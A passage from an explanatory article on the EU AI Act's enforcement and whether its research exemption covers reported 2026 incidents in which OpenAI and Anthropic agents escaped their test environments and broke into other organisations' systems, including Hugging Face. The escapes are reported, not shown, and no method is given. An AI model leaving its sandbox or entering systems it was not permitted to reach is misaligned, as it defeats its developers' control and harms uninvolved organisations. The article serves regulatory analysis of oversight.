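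The EU's AI Act is law too, but the parts now in force that matter most here apply to companies that develop AI models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported in July that the office would be able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover, and that a unit of 36 people would do this work. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes tools for reporting suspected violations, including one for whistleblowers at AI companies.

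The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission notes that a later law postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A support agent that answers questions about kettles would probably not count as high-risk. So for now, the Act gives the shop little guidance on limiting its agent's permissions or monitoring its tool calls.

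In the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that the European Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. In October the Commission called its scientific panel to a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

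Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that month that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It also cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

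*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report of 4 December, based on unnamed sources, that the European Commission could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so it had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

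### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The investigations could fail because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, this exemption covers the labs' testing. The argument seems strongest for OpenAI, because MLex describes the models that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face as unreleased.

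However, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether an escape counts as such testing. The labs meant to test their models in isolation, but the models acted on real systems belonging to organizations that had not agreed to take part. A court could give the most weight to the company's plan or to the effects.

The Commission may not need to settle that. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, in which case the exemption would not apply. It intends to judge each incident separately. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case would then be about the developer's precautions, but the Commission would still have to explain why the exemption didn't apply.

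Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument is a good reason to want the Act to cover such agents, but it doesn't establish that the present wording covers them.

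Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, doubts that the Act would achieve much even if it applied. He told MLex that the AI Office can only impose fines and can't keep a model off the European market. His first claim understates the Act, which lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine the developer if it doesn't comply. His second is more convincing, because a model that remains available on the internet may be hard to keep out of Europe whatever the Commission orders.

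If the exemption does cover these incidents, Lagodinsky thinks the EU would need to update the Act. In his view, the risk begins when the technology exists, so a law that applies only after public release comes too late. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, since OpenAI's models reached another company's systems before OpenAI had released them to anyone.
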